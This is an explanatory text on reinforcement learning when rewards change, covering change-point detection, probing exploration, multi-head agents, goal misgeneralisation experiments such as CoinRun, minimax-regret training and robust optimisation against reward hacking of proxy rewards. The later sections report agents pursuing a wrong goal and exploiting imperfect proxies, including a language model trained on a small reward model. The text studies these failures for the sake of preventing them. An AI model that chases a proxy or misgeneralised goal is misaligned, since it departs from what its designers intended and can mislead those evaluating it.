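The most direct sign of a change is a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A single error may just be noise, so a detector has to add up evidence over many steps. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, build on an older statistic called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

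$$L_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t).$$

$L_t$ is positive if the latest outcome is more likely under the new conditions than under the old ones. The agent raises an alarm when the running total $W_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Setting $h = |\log \alpha|$ keeps the rate of false alarms at or below $\alpha$, so if nothing changes, at least $1/\alpha$ steps pass on average before an alarm. For small $\alpha$, the worst-case expected delay after a real change is about

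$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average of $L_t$ after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions.

Suppose the ladder is noisy, and cashing in at level 3 used to give a reward nine times out of ten. The table shows roughly how many cash-ins the agent needs to detect a fall in that rate.

| False alarms allowed | Now pays 50% of the time | Now pays 80% of the time |
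|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 104 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 156 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 27 | 311 |

Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. The size of the change affects the delay far more. On the original ladder, where payouts are certain, one failure at level 3 proves that something has changed. If the threshold falls to 2, $D$ is zero for an agent that keeps its old policy, so the formula gives an infinite delay.

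If the reward noise is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ and the change shifts the mean reward by $d$, then a reward-prediction error of $e$ adds $L = (d/\sigma^2)(e - d/2)$ to the evidence that the reward has changed. After the change, $L$ averages $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so halving $d$ quadruples the delay before detection. If the loss per step is proportional to $d$, the total loss before detection then doubles. *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020) proves a bound with this pattern for bandits, which are single-state decision problems. If a change is too small to alter the best action, detecting it late loses no reward.

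False alarms are also harmful, because an agent that restarts after one discards accurate values. The agent built by Alegre and colleagues limits this loss by keeping a library of models and policies, so it can return to an old policy if the old conditions come back. It has to learn its models from experience, whereas the standard guarantees for CUSUM assume that the distributions before and after the change are known.

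### Looking where the old policy doesn't go

More sensitive statistics can't detect a change that never affects the data. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) makes this point about hidden changes in dynamics and concludes that the agent must intervene to find them. The same reasoning applies to hidden changes in the reward.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) schedule regular episodes in which the agent ignores its policy and acts at random. The agent uses the results only to test whether rewards or transitions have changed, keeping a separate history of both for each combination of state, action and step of the episode. If it detects a shift in any history, it discards what it has learned and starts again.

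On the ladder, a random agent cashes in at level 2 once in eight episodes. If one episode in 20 is a probe, the agent discovers a fall in the threshold from 3 to 2 after about 160 episodes on average. Each probe lowers expected return by 6.44, or 0.32 per episode when averaged over all episodes, while an agent that misses the lower threshold loses 0.81 per episode. Probing is therefore worthwhile only if the threshold falls fairly often or stays low for a long time. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) similarly divides the regret of such methods into regret from forced exploration, from delay and from ordinary learning after the restart.

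Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no tabular algorithm can keep its total regret below the order of

$$\sqrt{SAH^3NT},$$

where $N$ is the number of changes over $T$ episodes, and $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. Their method matches this up to logarithmic factors if the changes are far enough apart and the agent can reach the places where they occur. The proof varies the transitions, so it doesn't settle whether changes in the reward alone are easier to handle.

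A detector with strong theoretical guarantees can still fail in practice. MASTER, previously the leading method that needs no advance knowledge of the changes, tests whether the agent's results are worse than a stable environment would allow. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that this test would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes before it could trigger. They also report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound that they don't think can be repaired.

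### One state, two right actions

Old data cause a different problem when the reward switches back and forth. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, trained an agent to swing a pendulum to 90 degrees on one side, then to 90 degrees on the other, switching every 20,000 steps. The observations were the same in both tasks. An agent with one network and a shared replay buffer learned to hold the pendulum at 0 degrees, a compromise that is poor for both tasks, because it had no input indicating which goal applied. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, since the buffer contained data from both tasks.

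The alternative, OWL, shares the early layers of the network but has a separate output layer, or head, for each task. During training, the agent receives a signal when the task switches and empties its replay buffer each time. During testing, it must choose a head itself, so it compares each head's value predictions with the rewards it receives and favours heads with small temporal-difference errors.

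On the pendulum, this worked almost as well as telling the agent which task it faced. Kessler and colleagues then trained agents on two sets of five small mazes. The table shows the agents' final scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Five one-wall mazes | Three one-wall mazes and two with keys |
|---|---|---|
| One network, shared buffer | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, task inferred | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL, task given | 0.85 | 0.60 |
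| A separate head and buffer for each task | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The mazes differ in the positions of their walls and doors, so only the pendulum experiment changes the reward alone. In the mazes, choosing heads at random also did well. OWL's selection rule beat random choice on the first set of mazes with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance, and the two did not differ significantly on the second.

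Choosing the head that predicted the highest value failed, and the ladder shows one way this can happen. At level 0, a head trained for threshold 3 predicts 7.29 and one trained for threshold 5 predicts 5.90. An agent that follows the higher prediction always picks the first head, even when the threshold is 5 and doing so earns no reward.

On the ladder, prediction errors wouldn't show the agent which head was right until it collected its reward, which would end the episode. Both heads correctly predict no reward for climbing, and each head's values are consistent from one level to the next, so both have zero error all the way up. A related weakness, noted by Kessler and colleagues, is that heads trained on sparse rewards may have smaller errors simply because their rewards are rare, so the agent may choose them too often.

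### When two goals coincide in training

Announcing a change helps only if the policy has learned to use the announcement. Suppose the ladder agent receives the threshold as an input, but the threshold is 3 in every training episode. "Climb to the threshold" and "climb to level 3" then earn the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other. If the agent has learned to climb to level 3, it will ignore an announcement that the threshold is now 5.

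*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained to achieve. The main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The reward rule never changed, so having the correct reward function during training doesn't prevent the problem.

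The agent's success rate can hide its failure to seek the coin, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of randomised levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it continued to the right after passing it.

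Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour and not by shape.
- An agent rewarded only for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

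Langosco and colleagues also examined the value function in CoinRun. The agent had a policy that chose actions and a separate critic that estimated value and helped train the policy. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A policy and a critic can therefore learn different substitutes for the reward even if they agree throughout training, so inspecting the value function may not reveal what the policy will do in new conditions.

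### How much training must vary

Varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem, even when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. It kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues made the area where the cheese could appear quite large.

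Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variation in the training levels may not be enough to prevent a policy from pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the two goals require different behaviour in only a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then falls at most $\alpha$ short of the best average return. If training can stop at any policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha \le \epsilon$, it can stop at the policy that pursues the wrong goal.

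Suppose the ladder's threshold is 3 in 99 per cent of training episodes and 5 in the rest. An agent that always stops at level 3 earns 7.22 on average, while the best possible average is 7.28. A designer could easily mistake the shortfall of 0.06 for noise. If the threshold later becomes 5 in every episode, the same agent earns nothing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the largest regret (here, its shortfall in a single level). The agent that always stops at level 3 has a regret of 5.90 when the threshold is 5, so training would concentrate on that threshold even if it was rare in the original mixture. They prove that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the smallest achievable maximum regret loses at most $\epsilon$ under any distribution of the same levels, assuming the policy observes which level it is in. An agent that can't observe the threshold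 can't avoid all regret.

The experiments used two cheese mazes and a game with keys and chests. In one maze and the key game, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced the wrong goal unless the two goals required different behaviour in at least about 10 per cent of the levels. In the other maze, 1 per cent was enough. The most advanced regret-based method worked in all three environments whenever such levels made up at least 0.001 per cent of the mixture, the lowest non-zero share tested.

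That method was given the best possible return for every level, which a designer usually doesn't know. When it used the best return the agent had achieved so far instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The agent rarely achieved a high return on the unfamiliar levels by chance, so its estimated regret there was small. The approach also needs a training environment that can produce the unfamiliar levels and a reward that is correct in them.

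### Training against a set of rewards

A designer who expects the reward to change without warning can train one policy to do reasonably well under every plausible reward. The usual objective is the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, R),$$

where $J(\pi,R)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of plausible rewards. If the ladder's threshold could be 3, 4 or 5 and the agent can't see which, the solution is again to go to the top, for a guaranteed 5.90. If the threshold was 3 all along, this costs 1.39, or 19 per cent of the best return.

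Maximising worst-case return can fail if the set contains a case where no policy can succeed. If the threshold might also be 6, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so they all tie. Minimising maximum regret avoids this, because every policy has zero regret at threshold 6. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise show that optimising worst-case return can produce the wrong goal when even the best policy does badly in some levels.

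Listing the plausible rewards is rarely as easy as listing thresholds. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set by correlation instead. They start from a reference policy and a proxy, an imperfect reward available for training. The true reward can be any function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ over the states and actions the reference policy visits. They rescale the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over those visits, and solve for the worst reward in the set. The agent then maximises

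$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. For true rewards on the same scale, this expression is a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy.

For example, suppose a reference policy chooses equally among four options, two of which the proxy rates at +1 and two at –1. If $r$ is 0.8, always choosing the same good option guarantees only –0.05, slightly worse than the reference policy, because the true reward may favour the other good option. Choosing equally between the two good options guarantees 0.8. The objective therefore discourages the agent from favouring one option over another that the proxy rates equally.

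The guarantee also keeps the agent in states that the reference policy visits. The correlation places no limit on the reward in other states, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy is the old ladder policy, which never climbs above level 3, an agent trained this way would also stay at or below level 3. It would be protected against many errors in the reward, but it could not collect a payout that had moved to level 5.

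Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method that trains on the original reward (the proxy) and penalises the agent for departing from the reference policy. The table shows each method's score under the proxy and under the true reward. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the reference policy, and the scales differ between environments.

| Environment | ORPO, original reward | Worst-case training, original reward | ORPO, true reward | Worst-case training, true reward |
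|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 3.41 | 3.63 | 16.91 | 12.70 |
| Pandemic response | 1.75 | 1.25 | –1.04 | 1.25 |
| Glucose control | 100.48 | 102.66 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Tomato watering | 6.83 | 4.68 | 6.28 | 4.56 |
| Language model | 0.63 | 0.84 | 8.30 | 5.38 |

Worst-case training had a better worst-case score than ORPO in all five environments, by a factor of about 70 in traffic control. If the original reward was right, worst-case training scored about 30 per cent lower than ORPO in pandemic response and tomato watering, and no lower in the other three. But ORPO is also a cautious method, so these figures understate the loss relative to an agent trained on the original reward without such caution. Under the true reward used in each test, worst-case training did worse than ORPO in three of the five environments.

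A narrower set of rewards can reduce the loss in performance. In pandemic response, Liu and colleagues also trained an agent that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features, as successor features do. It scored 7.60 under the original reward and 3.65 under the true one, both better than ORPO's scores. Its worst-case advantage shrank when they allowed rewards based on features missing from training.

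The designer also has to choose $r$ without knowing the true reward. In tomato watering, the reference policy has a true return of 5.96 before rescaling. Training with $r$ between 0.2 and 0.6 raised the return to 6.65–8.24, but the other four values tested produced returns of about 1 or less. Liu and colleagues choose the value with the best worst-case return and suggest starting with a moderate value.

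### A language model under a second reward model

The language-model test in the table measures a limited kind of transfer between rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a language model using scores from a reward model with 70 million parameters, then evaluated it with a reward model of 8 billion parameters, which served as the true reward. They also tested an ensemble, which combines several reward models to make their errors harder to exploit. These are the scores before rescaling:

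| Method | Small reward model | Large reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | –0.29 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | –0.23 | 16.51 |
| Worst-case training | –0.21 | 16.32 |
| Ensemble | –0.17 | 16.12 |

All three methods improved on the reference policy under both reward models, so some of what the language model learned from the small reward model carried over. But the ensemble did best of the three under the small reward model and worst under the large one, while ORPO did the opposite, so a higher score under the old reward was a poor guide to which policy to keep under the new one. The language model had no further training with the large reward model, so the test doesn't measure how quickly it would adapt or whether its old value network would help.
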